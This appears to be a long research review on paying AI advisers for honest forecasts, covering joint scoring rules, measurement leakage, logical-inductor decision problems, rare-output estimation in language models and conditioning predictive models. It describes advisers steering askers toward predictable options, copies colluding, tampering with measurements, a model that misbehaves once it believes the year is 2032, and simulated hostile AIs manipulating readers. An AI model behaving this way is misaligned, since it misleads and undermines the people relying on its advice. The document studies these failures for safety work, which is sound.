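Boeken and colleagues prove a general version. If outcomes are put on a scale from zero to one and any two options are known to differ in expected value by more than some amount, the asker can safely add an accuracy score multiplied by that amount. The accuracy score can cover the whole range of outcomes, so the asker can also learn how risky the recommended option is. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result does not rule this out, because it covers cases where two options are so nearly equal that any reward for accuracy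 could decide between them. The guarantee is cautious. The closest treatments, A and C, differ by 0.1 on the rescaled measure, which limits w to 0.01 in the hospital's original units. The guarantee also requires the asker to know something about the options' values in advance, because it depends on a known minimum difference between them.

Some askers want to avoid unpredictable options. Chen and colleagues prove that a score can lead the adviser to the asker's favourite option exactly when some convex function of the outcome probabilities represents the asker's preferences. The mean minus a multiple of the variance is such a function, so a hospital that considers B too risky can choose w to match its dislike of risk. The mean plus a multiple of the variance is not convex, so no score works for an asker who likes risk in that way.

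The adviser's attitude to risk also matters, because the formulas assume that it cares only about its average payment. With g(x) = x²/2, an adviser who names B gains 49.5 points when the patient is cured and loses 40.5 when the treatment fails, which happens one time in ten. A human expert might prefer to name A to avoid the large loss. An AI system that maximises its average reward has no such preference, though a few unlucky results early in training could still lead it to avoid B.

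Paying the adviser in line with the outcome can also be expensive, because the adviser earns as much for telling the hospital what it already knows as for discovering something new. The hospital can subtract a fixed fee without affecting the incentives. But it must set the fee before seeing the advice, and if the fee is too high, an adviser who is free to refuse will.

### A stake in the outcome and its measurement

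An obvious objection is that the payment f × U − f²/2 makes the adviser want the measured outcome to be high, however that comes about. Once it has forecast a recovery of 9, each extra point of measured recovery raises its payment by nine. An adviser paid for accuracy also has a stake in the measurement, since it gains if the result matches its forecast, but it has no lasting preference for high results over low ones.

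The adviser's preference for high outcomes does no harm as long as the measurement is sound, because the hospital wants high outcomes too. It can do harm when a treatment improves the measurement more than the patient. Suppose a drug hides symptoms on the day of the check-up, so that patients rate 9.5 that day but would rate 3 a month later. The adviser will name this drug and correctly forecast 9.5. No formula based on that check-up can help, because a drug that works would produce the same ratings. The hospital has to measure something better, such as recovery after a year.

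The adviser may also influence the measurement through its own report. *Beyond Self-Resolution* gives the example of a company that asks service providers how to move its software to a new system. A single language model could read their proposals, choose a provider, judge whether the work succeeded and decide the payment. A provider could then write a proposal that persuades the model to judge its work by easy standards. Separate calls to the model don't fully solve this, because language models used as judges tend to favour text they recognise as their own.

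The paper's remedy, settlement factorization, is a rule that the adviser's report may influence the decision, but once the asker has decided, it must not influence the result used to pay the adviser. In the software example, the company would pay according to hidden tests, records of how the system ran and later audits. The company would still need a good payment formula, because under squared error providers could steer it towards predictable plans even if the tests were fully independent.

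Real measurements are rarely perfectly independent, so the paper defines leakage, ε, as the largest amount by which the probability of any set of results can differ between the actual measurement process and an independent process chosen in advance. If L is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments, leakage reduces the advantage of honest advice by at most 2Lε.

For the hospital, this gives a limit on how much bad advice can cost. Suppose it pays the adviser c dollars per point of recovery, and the adviser would gain up to D dollars from some other treatment being chosen, perhaps because it owns shares in the manufacturer. Payments then range over 10c dollars, and the treatment it names can be worse than the best one by at most

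20ε + D/c

With a leakage of 5 percent, an outside interest of $50 and a payment of $100 per point, the limit is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. Raising the payment to $1,000 per point cuts the second term to 0.05, because the outside interest is now small relative to the pay. The first term stays at 1, because higher pay raises the reward for exploiting the measurement in the same proportion as the reward for good advice.

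Random audits reduce the leakage itself. If the hospital uses an independent assessment for half of its patients, chosen by lottery, the leakage falls from 5 to 2.5 percent and the first term from 1 point to 0.5. The adviser's report must not affect which patients are audited, or the adviser could save its bad advice for the cases least likely to be checked.

The hospital can test for leakage by swapping the adviser's report for a different one, keeping the patient's record the same, and checking whether the assessor's rating changes. This test misses biases that don't depend on the report. Doctors who give A to 60 percent of their patients may rate its results generously, and an adviser paid according to their ratings has a reason to recommend A. The option priors would then affect the advice through the ratings, even if the hospital always follows the advice. The paper shows that pandering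 to such a fixed bias can do as much damage as the 2Lε limit allows, while an adviser that only influences its own rating can do half as much. Assessors can't favour the familiar treatment if they don't know which one a patient received.

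## Two advisers scored against each other

An adviser paid for accurate forecasts can gain by steering the asker to a predictable option, because nobody tests its forecasts for the others. Rubi Hudson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, found that adding a second adviser can remove this incentive. The method in his *Joint Scoring Rules*, published in 2025, has four steps:

1. Two advisers separately forecast the result of every option.
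2. Where their forecasts for an option differ, the asker believes the more favourable one.
3. The asker takes the option that then looks best, and scores both advisers' forecasts for it with the same proper scoring rule.
4. Each adviser receives its own score minus its rival's.

With more than two advisers, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The payments add up to zero, so one adviser can gain only if another loses.

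### Why steering stops paying

Take the company choosing between a custom bid, with a 50 percent chance of winning, and a standard bid, with a 10 percent chance. A single adviser gained by forecasting 0.05 for the custom bid. Suppose an adviser tries this while its rival forecasts 0.5. The company believes the rival and submits the custom bid, so the adviser's expected penalty is

0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.4525

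The rival scores 0.25, so the adviser is 0.2025 behind. The table shows all four combinations when both advisers forecast 0.1 for the standard bid.

| Adviser on custom bid | Rival on custom bid | Bid submitted | Adviser's penalty | Rival's penalty | Adviser's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Custom | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Custom | 0.4525 | 0.25 | −0.2025 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Standard | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
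| 0.5 | 0.05 | Custom | 0.25 | 0.4525 | 0.2025 |

If both advisers understate the custom bid, both penalties fall to 0.09, but neither gets ahead. Either could then gain 0.2025 by switching to an honest forecast, so the shared lie is unstable. Shared exaggeration is unstable too. If both forecast 0.9 for the standard bid, the company submits it. An adviser that switches to 0.1 gains 0.64, and the company still submits the standard bid because it believes the rival's 0.9.

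In general, if the true probability is p, the adviser forecasts f and the rival forecasts g, the adviser's expected lead is

(g − p)² − (f − p)²

The variance term, p(1 − p), appears in both penalties and cancels, so the hospital's treatment D, whose results never vary, would have no advantage. The correction by Boeken and colleagues needs repeated trials to cancel the term.

*Joint Scoring Rules* gives a medical example. Some intensive-care patients have a 90 percent chance of dying, which extra care would lower to 20 percent. A single adviser scores best by forecasting a death rate above 90 percent with extra care, so that the hospital withholds that care and the adviser is scored on the more predictable outcome. If a rival honestly forecasts 20 percent, the hospital gives the care and the dishonest adviser scores far worse than the rival.

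### What Hudson proved

The main theorem is about equilibria, in which no adviser can gain by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the asker takes the option it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and all the advisers forecast that option honestly. Othman and Sandholm's theorem rules this out for a single adviser with symmetric scores. Hudson assumes that the asker can rank any two forecasts and that the advisers care only about their expected scores. He also makes the much stronger assumption that every adviser knows the true probabilities for every option.

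With two advisers, an asker who maximises expected value and doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecasts can average the forecasts instead. With three, averaging can fail. Suppose the custom bid has a 70 percent chance and the standard bid 60 percent, but all three advisers put the custom bid at zero and the standard bid at 60 percent. Even if one adviser changes its forecasts to 100 percent for the custom bid and zero for the standard bid, the custom bid's average rises only to 33 percent, while the standard bid's is still 40 percent. The company still submits the standard bid, so no adviser can profit by correcting the error alone.

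Two of the three advisers could correct it together. The 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging works for any number of advisers if groups can cooperate in this way. The asker can also pick one adviser at random and take the option that is best according to that adviser's forecasts.

Hudson proves that the form of the score is essentially unique. Any symmetric score that produces these results for every way the asker might rank outcomes must compare each adviser with the others as described. Developers are therefore unlikely to create this incentive by accident.

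The method can also handle long lists. A funder with a million projects can split them into halves, ask what would happen if it chose from each half, keep the better half and repeat. About 20 rounds are enough, because the advisers can anticipate the later rounds and forecast the result of the best project in each half. As a shortcut, an adviser can predict which project the funder will end up choosing, and the advisers then make a single comparison between that project and the rest of the list. But both procedures reduce only the funder's work. To forecast the result of choosing from half a million projects, an adviser must already know which one is best.

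### Forecasts for options not taken

Hudson calls the method "quasi-strictly proper". An adviser does strictly best by being honest about the option the asker takes, but a lie about the other options does just as well if it leaves the choice unchanged. In the bidding example, both advisers could give the standard bid any chance below 0.5 without losing anything. They also have little reason to study options they expect the asker to reject.

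A rival can punish some of these lies. Suppose the standard bid's true chance is 0.45 and an adviser forecasts 0.2. The rival can forecast just over 0.5, so that the company submits the standard bid. The rival's error then adds about 0.0025 to its expected penalty, while the adviser's error adds 0.0625. Forecasts for options that are nearly the best must therefore be nearly right. But if the true chance is 0.1, the rival would have to exaggerate by 0.4, which would add more to its own penalty than any lie it could punish would add to the adviser's. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme lies more heavily, because an adviser that rules out something that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

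In theory, the asker can make honesty strictly best for every option by always choosing an option the advisers disagree on, if there is one. This works only if honest advisers give exactly the same forecasts. With even slight errors in their forecasts, the asker would choose options for reasons unrelated to the options' value.

A little randomness is more practical. Suppose the company submits the better-looking bid 99 percent of the time and the other one 1 percent. An adviser that misreports either bid will then score lower, on average, than an honest rival, so with two advisers the company doesn't need to divide the score by the bid's chance of being submitted. But without the division, the incentive to be accurate about the rarer bid is weak, since an error of 0.4 lowers the adviser's score by only 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016 on average. An asker who wants equal effort on every option still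 has to weight the scores and accept that they will be noisier.

The asker can also leave dangerous options out of the lottery. For example, a hospital could give the best-looking treatment 98 percent of the time and otherwise draw from the other treatments with a forecast recovery of at least 3. It would get honest forecasts for A, B and C without ever giving D. If the advisers all understated C to keep it out of the lottery, one of them could gain by reporting its true value. Hudson proves that under such rules the asker takes each option exactly as often as it would if it knew the true probabilities. A single adviser could lie about C to exclude it, so the earlier method must give every option some chance.

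### Training in a simulated world

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated asker chose an option at random, with higher chances for options with higher forecast value. To encourage steering, Hudson let training adjust the forecasts based on both their accuracy and their effect on the asker's choice.

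A model trained alone became the most accurate about the options the asker took, but its accuracy across all options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the asker's results stopped improving. Hudson then trained models against a rival. In one version, the rival was an exact copy. In the other, one model produced both sets of forecasts with different parts randomly switched off for each, so the forecasts differed slightly. In both versions, accuracy across all options kept rising and the asker did significantly better than with the lone model.

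In another experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Training it against an exact copy worked about as well as blocking the training signal that rewarded steering. Training with two slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than blocking the signal, and gave the asker better results. It also appeared to work better than training against an exact copy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

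The exact copy matched the blocked signal, as one would expect, because identical forecasts always tie. Changing the asker's choice cannot improve either score, so only the pressure to be accurate remains. Developers who can block the signal directly therefore don't need a copy for that purpose. A rival is more useful when a model plans its answers to get a high score, or when developers keep whichever version performs best. The simulation tested neither case. Because its asker gave every option some chance, it also did not directly test the main theorem, in which the asker always takes the option that looks best.

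### When the advisers know different things

The incentive to steer can return if one adviser knows more than the other. Suppose the rival believes and reports that the custom bid has a 30 percent chance and the standard bid 40 percent, while the better-informed adviser knows the true chances are 50 and 10 percent. If the better-informed adviser reports the true chances, the company submits the custom bid and the adviser leads by (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04. If it instead forecasts 5 percent for the custom bid, the company believes the rival and submits the standard bid, and the adviser leads by (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09. The adviser therefore gains by steering the company to the bid its rival is most wrong about.

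The advice no longer favours options just for being predictable, but it may favour unfamiliar ones, where the advisers' knowledge differs most. Believing the more favourable forecast adds to this problem, even if both advisers are honest. If forecasts for unusual options are less accurate, one of the two advisers is more likely to overrate such an option, and the asker then takes it. The overoptimistic adviser loses points afterwards, which helps with future decisions but not this one.

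Hudson spent much of the project looking for a method that works when advisers have private information, and came to doubt that one exists. One difficulty is that the asker's choice reveals something about what the other advisers reported, so an adviser should forecast an option's result given that the asker chose it. This brings back the selection effect from decision markets. Hudson conjectures that advisers who repeatedly publish forecasts could eventually share all their information, but an adviser might publish misleading forecasts early to make its rivals do worse later.

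He also hopes that equally capable advisers will have similar beliefs, so that guessing a rival's weak points is not worth the effort. This seems more plausible when the advisers differ only slightly than when one can see a database the other cannot.

### Copies and collusion

Two copies of one model share the same beliefs, including the mistaken ones. If both sincerely but wrongly believe that the custom bid has a 5 percent chance of winning, the company will always submit the standard bid and never discover the error. Occasionally choosing a bid at random would expose it, but the copies would still tie. The company should therefore record each adviser's ordinary penalty as well as its lead, because two equally bad advisers have the same lead as two perfect ones.

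Copies may also reason about each other in a way that removes the incentive to be honest. A copy that follows causal decision theory treats its rival's forecast as fixed, so it expects to lose by lying. But a copy that follows evidential decision theory may take its own answer as evidence of what the other copy will say, and so expect a tie whatever it reports. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that the copies reason causally.

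Ordinary collusion is harder because any points that one adviser gains come from the other. The advisers can still collude if both have a goal other than points. Suppose the company pays $100 per point, and both advisers agree to understate the custom bid. Breaking the agreement would earn an adviser $20.25. If each adviser gets an outside benefit worth more than that when the company submits the standard bid, neither has a reason to break the agreement. Higher pay raises the outside benefit needed to sustain collusion, but it may have no effect on two copies of a model that share a goal.

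Advisers also gain nothing by making the world less predictable because, as Hudson points out, this hurts them all equally. But an adviser that can act on the world may still try to make its own forecast come true. If its rival expects Bob to win an election, it could forecast a win for Alice and bribe Bob to withdraw. Hudson responds that a predictive model can, by default, only make predictions.

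### Oesterheld's simpler alternative

Caspar Oesterheld, who had worked with Conitzer on paying a single adviser by outcome, asked Hudson what the contest adds over a simpler arrangement with two advisers. In that arrangement, one adviser recommends an option and receives a share of the resulting value. The other forecasts that option's result and receives an ordinary proper score. The company would get an honest recommendation to submit the custom bid and an honest forecast of 0.5, even if the advisers had different information.

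However, the company must not let the forecast affect its decision. If it rejected any recommended bid with a forecast below 0.3, and imposed no penalty when it did so, the forecaster could avoid its expected penalty of 0.25 by reporting 0.05. The company can use the forecast to learn what to expect, but using it to veto bids would give the forecaster a new reason to lie.

Hudson replied that his method doesn't require the asker to specify a formula for the value of outcomes. He argued that if people could write down everything they care about, they could train an AI to pursue that directly. Oesterheld answered that his own method requires the asker to rate only the outcome that actually happens. Under Hudson's method, the asker has to compare forecasts covering many possible outcomes for every option, which may be much harder.

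Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the possible consequences than to let a formula effectively make the choice. Oesterheld pointed out that a person can do this with a single adviser too, by choosing from its forecasts and then rewarding it according to how good the outcome was. He also worried that people who judge forecasts instead of outcomes give advisers a reason to look for options whose forecasts merely look good.

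After discussing the contest with Johannes Treutlein, Hudson's co-author on the early work, Oesterheld identified one clear advantage. The contest works for almost any consistent ranking of forecasts, including that of an asker who likes risk, for whom there may be no single-adviser score. Oesterheld did not consider this very important, because he thinks askers should usually maximise expected value.

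Oesterheld's design is therefore stronger when the asker wants the option with the highest expected value and can measure that value, because it does not need shared beliefs. The contest is more attractive when an adviser might tamper with the measurement, because neither adviser gains from a high result in itself. But if the forecasts covered only the rating on the day of the check-up, the contest, like payment by outcome, would not protect the hospital from the drug that hides symptoms that day.

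### Deciding which outcomes to forecast

Oesterheld objected that full forecasts are too large to compare. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) addresses this objection by having advisers compete to find the simplest set of outcomes that the asker needs to consider. All three work at Principled Agents, a nonprofit Hudson founded, which began with a £132,000 grant from the UK AI Security Institute.

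Their example is a choice between keeping an old software system and installing a new one. The table gives the probability of each outcome in percent.

| Outcome | Value | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Meets target | 9 | 65 | 30 |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Major failure | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The old system is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.6 compared with 7.45. It still leads if an adviser reports only the chance of "success" and the asker values success at 9.5. But if the adviser also combines the two kinds of failure and the asker values them at 2.5, the new system appears better, by 7.75 to 7.4, because the summary omits how many of the new system's failures are major.

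Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can always lead a single adviser to provide the right summary. With two advisers, the first proposes a summary and the second may add detail. Simpler summaries score higher, but if the added detail changes the asker's decision, the first adviser loses more than it could gain from simplicity. It should therefore propose the simplest summary that leads to a decision no added detail would change. In a variant, the first adviser can reply with further detail, and it avoids the penalty if this restores the original decision. Combining the method with the contest for accuracy also yields honest forecasts for the chosen option, but the advisers must again have the same beliefs.

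The paper's experiments test whether AI systems learn to give an asker enough information without giving too much. They don't test whether the systems stop steering the asker toward predictable options. In one experiment, a network chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a judge. After training, it revealed an average of 34.9 of the 784 pixels, and the judge identified 98.6 percent of the digits.

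In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 decide which of two programs was better without seeing their code. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Demanding brevity cut this to just under two but made the tests less useful. Prompts that explained the competitive scoring did better than ordinary prompts on both brevity and accuracy. The researchers ran only the first move, so no second adviser challenged the choice of tests.

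They also trained eight open models with the competitive rewards, using the same model as adviser, rival and judge. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less accurate. The smallest model proposed many more tests after training, apparently because the task was too difficult for it to learn the scheme.

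## Questions about options that almost never happen

Two competing advisers lose nothing by misreporting an option that the asker is certain to reject. But even an honest adviser then has nothing correct to report, because the formula for the conditional expectation, E[U × I(a)] / P(a), becomes zero divided by zero. When P(a) is tiny instead of zero, the question has an answer, but slight errors can change it completely, and the rare cases in which the asker chooses a may be very strange.

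### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It compares E[U | takes the five] with E[U | takes the ten] and picks the action with the higher value. Suppose it is sure that it will take the five. It correctly expects $5 from doing so, but it may expect any amount from taking the ten, because no observation can contradict a belief about cases with probability zero. If it expects $0 from the ten, it takes the five, as it was sure it would, and never learns that the ten would have given it more.

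A system that learns the value of its options from experience can make this mistake, though a person looking at two bills wouldn't. The company that never submitted custom bids because of one low forecast was in the same position as such a system.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same trap for logical inductors. These are idealised programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, such as what a computer program will output, by simulating a market in which simple trading programs bet against each other. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets that value taking the $5 at $5 and taking the $10 at nothing. The agent relies on these prices and takes the $5. The trader's bets on the $5 were accurate, and the market cancels its bets on the $10 because the agent didn't take it. The trader therefore loses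 nothing and can do the same in the next round. Decision markets have a milder form of this fault. They refund bets on options that aren't chosen, so traders gain little by correcting the price of an unlikely option.

One reader suggested giving other traders enough money to keep the market's probability for each action above some minimum. Another replied that this would not work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten, regardless of the market's probabilities. Other readers pointed out that a logical inductor can avoid this trap if it fully accepts whatever it has proved, because it is easy to prove that taking the ten yields $10. But logical inductors are meant for harder decisions, where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action would yield.

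### Forced exploration

The usual remedy is to make the agent take every action with some small probability, whatever its estimates are. Bets on the ten then sometimes count, and the agent learns to take the ten nearly all the time. For agents that reason by proof, the equivalent is the "chicken rule", which makes the agent take any action it has proved it won't take. A sound system can therefore never prove that the agent won't take a given action.

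As with the hospital's lottery, some of the random choices made in forced exploration will be bad. According to the post, a more serious problem is that an action taken at random may have different results from the same action taken on purpose.

Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability that a predictor gave to its taking the five. The predictor knows as much as the agent does, but neither knows in advance when the agent will explore. If the agent takes the five 99 percent of the time, it receives $99 from the predictor, so it makes $104 with the five and $109 when it explores the ten. It learns that the ten is worth $5 more and switches. The predictor soon expects the ten, and the agent now makes only $11 with the ten and $6 when it explores the five. When it explores, it still finds that the ten is worth $5 more, although it made far more when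 it usually took the five.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the asker wants to know. Exploration correctly measures E[U | do(a)] for a single surprise choice, and a causal decision theorist would accept that. But a recommendation often becomes a policy that other people can foresee. A shop that offers discounts on randomly chosen days may find that sales rise. If it then adopts a weekly discount, customers may put off purchases until the discount day. To measure that effect, the shop would have to randomise whole policies, keeping each in place long enough for customers to notice.

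### Conditional oracles

*edt solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* is an attempt to get the benefit of exploration without exploring. It starts from the observation that the agent can hold its false belief about what the ten would yield only while it gives taking the ten zero probability.

A conditional oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether the probability of one event, given another, is above a certain number. The agent asks it which action gives a better chance of a good result, then takes that action. Requiring correct answers isn't enough, because any answer is allowed when the condition has probability zero. The post therefore also requires the oracle to be the limit of a series of slightly inaccurate oracles, each of which gives every possible set of answers some probability. With any oracle in the series, the agent takes the ten at least occasionally, so the question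 of what the ten yields has a definite answer, which favours the ten. This remains true in the limit, where the agent takes the ten with probability one.

Game theorists use a similar idea, called the trembling hand, to rule out strategies that make sense only if nobody makes a mistake. The post proves that suitable oracles exist, but the proof does not give a practical way to build one.

The post's author later found a flaw that appears with three actions. The design handles these with two agents in a row. The first either ends the game with a payoff of 0 or passes control to the second, which chooses between payoffs of 0.5 and 1. The best play is to pass and then choose 1. But in the slightly inaccurate oracles, the second agent may choose 1 mainly in cases where the first agent has ended the game. If the game has ended in 60 percent of the cases where the second agent chooses 1, the average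 payoff given that choice is only 0.4, so the second agent chooses 0.5 instead. In the limit, the first agent never ends the game, but the possibility that it could still determines the second agent's choice.

This is a selection effect among cases that never happen. It would disappear if the two agents' rare deviations were independent, as in a lottery. The author suggested allowing questions with more than two possible answers, but considered the flaw serious for any problem with several decisions in a row.

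### Small errors in small numbers

An option with a tiny prior still has a conditional expectation, but it is a ratio of two tiny numbers, so small errors in either one can change the result a lot, as with a ratio of small market prices. If the estimated numerator, E[U × I(a)], is r times its true value and the estimated prior is s times its true value, the estimated conditional expectation is r/s times its true value. The errors cancel only if r = s.

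Simulating cases and counting how often the option comes up is a slow way to get the necessary precision. For an event of probability p, the typical relative error after n samples is about 1/√(np). Estimating a probability of one in a million to within about 10 percent takes 100 million samples.

### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, studies how to estimate such probabilities with far fewer samples. Its main concern is rare disasters. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. If testers struggled to forge documents that convinced it, they could randomise the details they were unsure of, such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the documents would be convincing. They could then estimate the probability of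 bad behaviour over all the documents.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods of estimating how often a language model would rank a given token first as the next token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and fed them eight kinds of random text, including English words, Spanish words and fragments of computer code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each kind of text. For each model and kind of text, they then chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method roughly 65,000 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

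Their more successful methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each result to correct for the change. Suppose only one input word in a million triggers the output. If the researcher draws that word 10 percent of the time, each success counts as 0.000001 / 0.1, or 0.00001. A tenth of the draws succeed, so the average over all draws is one in a million, which matches the true probability. Inverse-probability weighting uses the same correction.

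One version raises the probability of each input token according to how much it increases the target token's score. It treats every position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, and so can find combinations of tokens that work together. It aims to visit input x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × e^(s(x)/T)

where p(x) is the input's original probability, s(x) is the target token's score and T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the target's score in place of the reward.

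Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its scores, to estimate how often they would reach the values that produce the output. It doesn't search for inputs that trigger the output. The best version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns about 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works well only if the two parts are nearly independent.

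Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e against the true probability t with the Itakura–Saito loss, t/e − ln(t/e) − 1. A perfect estimate scores zero, one ten times too high scores 1.40, and one ten times too low scores 6.70. The table gives the average losses over the eight kinds of text.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
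| Bell curve fitted to scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The random walk did best on the two larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But its loss of 1.48 is as large as if every estimate were almost four times too low or about 11 times too high. This loss also understates the error to expect in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew.

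They remain interested in activation extrapolation because searching for inputs can fail completely. Some cryptographic functions scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the result as random. According to Hilton, the team has since turned to simpler networks with random weights, where it hopes to show that methods based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling.

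### A new measure and a new estimator

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the adjustment, because in practice nobody knows the true probabilities needed to fit it. Without it, the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest tokens. They propose a loss that stays finite:

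∫ (x − t) × (x + ε)^(−α) dx, from x = t to x = e

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. Multiplying the loss by t^(α−2) makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare tokens. When ε is zero, an α of 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and an α of 1.5 gives a loss of 2.96 for a tenfold error in either direction.

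The new estimator breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations and measures how far the target token's score is behind the leading token's score in each. It discards the activations where this gap is larger than a cut-off, copies the others, and changes the copies at random while keeping their gaps within the cut-off. It then tightens the cut-off and repeats the process until the target token has the highest score. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If half survive each time, 20 rounds give a probability of about one in a million.

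Parulekar and Liu tested this on the same small models. With an α of 1.5, their estimator did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With an α of 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better than their estimator. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare probabilities, and the loss with this α penalizes overestimates much less than underestimates.

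The new estimator relies on a fitted distribution of activations, which may be wrong in the extremes, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible input. The measured probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the typical relative error is 48 percent.

### From outputs to options

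These methods estimate how often a model produces an output, not how good an option is. To use them for choosing, an asker would need a model that generates realistic situations, decisions and outcomes, and would have to rate the outcome of each simulated case. The event would be the simulated decision-maker taking the option, which would be described by a whole passage of text rather than a single token. Parulekar and Liu mention 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that takes a step in this direction by estimating how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed question.

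Importance sampling seems better suited to this than activation extrapolation because it produces complete examples. The asker could take the samples in which the decision-maker chose the option and divide the weighted total of their outcomes by their total weight. Both totals would come from the same samples, so some of their errors would cancel. Activation extrapolation gives only a probability, so the asker would have to estimate P(a and success) and P(a) separately to find an option's success rate. If the first estimate were four times too high and the second four times too low, the success rate would be 16 times too high.

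Someone checking a system's safety may prefer a method that overestimates the probability of rare disasters, but the same bias may not help when options are compared by a ratio. Overestimating the numerator makes an option look better, and overestimating the option's prior, in the denominator, makes it look worse.

Even a perfect estimate would describe only the model's simulations, which may not match the world. If the simulations also contain selection effects, the ratio will still be E[U | a] instead of E[U | do(a)].

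### Explaining an unlikely condition

Asking a predictive model to assume that somebody took the option removes the need to wait for it to come up by chance. But the model must then infer the circumstances in which somebody would have taken it, and these may be unusual if the option is unlikely.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* illustrates this with the news that one of its authors, Evan Hubinger, has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. If the model also had the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there had been an earthquake. The extra information leads to a more drastic assumption because it rules out an ordinary explanation. Someone asking whether moving would be good for Hubinger would then get a forecast about life after an earthquake.

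The paper mainly concerns conditions that describe an implausibly good result. In 1990, the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game of chess was an exceptional human player, but by 2022 it was a computer. Similarly, if someone asks a model to continue a document that fully solves the problem of making AI safe, the model may assign a low probability to a human author. It may then predict what an advanced AI would write, perhaps a hostile one that wants to manipulate its readers.

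Bayes' rule shows when this becomes likely. Suppose the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to the existence of a hidden AI that would certainly produce the observed result. If people would produce that result one time in 100, they are about 100 times as likely as the AI to be responsible. If people would produce it one time in a million, the AI is about 100 times as likely as they are. The prior probability of a hidden AI therefore acts as a threshold, and conditions much less likely than that tend to make the AI the likelier explanation. The threshold is lower if the AI might not produce the result even if it could.

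The paper considers several ways to avoid this. One is to add a condition that makes advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroyed computer chip factories. But every added condition makes the whole description less probable, and a hidden AI could have faked the reports of the disaster. Another is to train the model only on older data, from a time when a hidden AI was less plausible, but then the model misses much of what it could have learned from newer data.

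A third approach is to split a large request into smaller ones that are each plausible. The asker must not feed one answer into the next question, because the chain could amount to a year's research appearing overnight, which is less plausible than the same research appearing over a year. Asking more questions also raises the chance of getting a bad answer. If each question has an independent probability p of drawing on a hostile AI, the asker can expect this to happen after about 1/p questions.

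The simplest suggestion is to use a less demanding condition. The asker can try increasingly demanding conditions and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without benefit. For example, someone choosing a charity project could ask what a typical grant to each project would achieve, without adding the condition that the result was spectacular.

An unlikely option is less of a problem if the asker gives an ordinary reason for it. For example, the asker can specify that a public lottery chose the project. With a million projects, each has a one-in-a-million probability, far below the floor in the example. But a hidden AI could rig the lottery for only one of them. If the model assigns every project the same probability of being that one, learning which project won doesn't make rigging any more likely. An implausibly good result, by contrast, is evidence for the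 kinds of causes that could produce it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* also suggests a random draw as an innocent cause for an event like Armstrong's erasure, but it warns that the model may still give weight to the possibility that somebody tampered with the random number generator.

A model may also recognise an unlikely description as a prompt. It might then predict what the prompt's author would write next, such as further instructions, instead of what would follow if the description were true. The paper describes this as a general obstacle to making models useful, which developers have to overcome anyway.

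### War or concession

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* describes an oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity must either fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or accept its territorial demands. People ask the oracle for the probability that their president will approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis, first if they fight and then if they concede.

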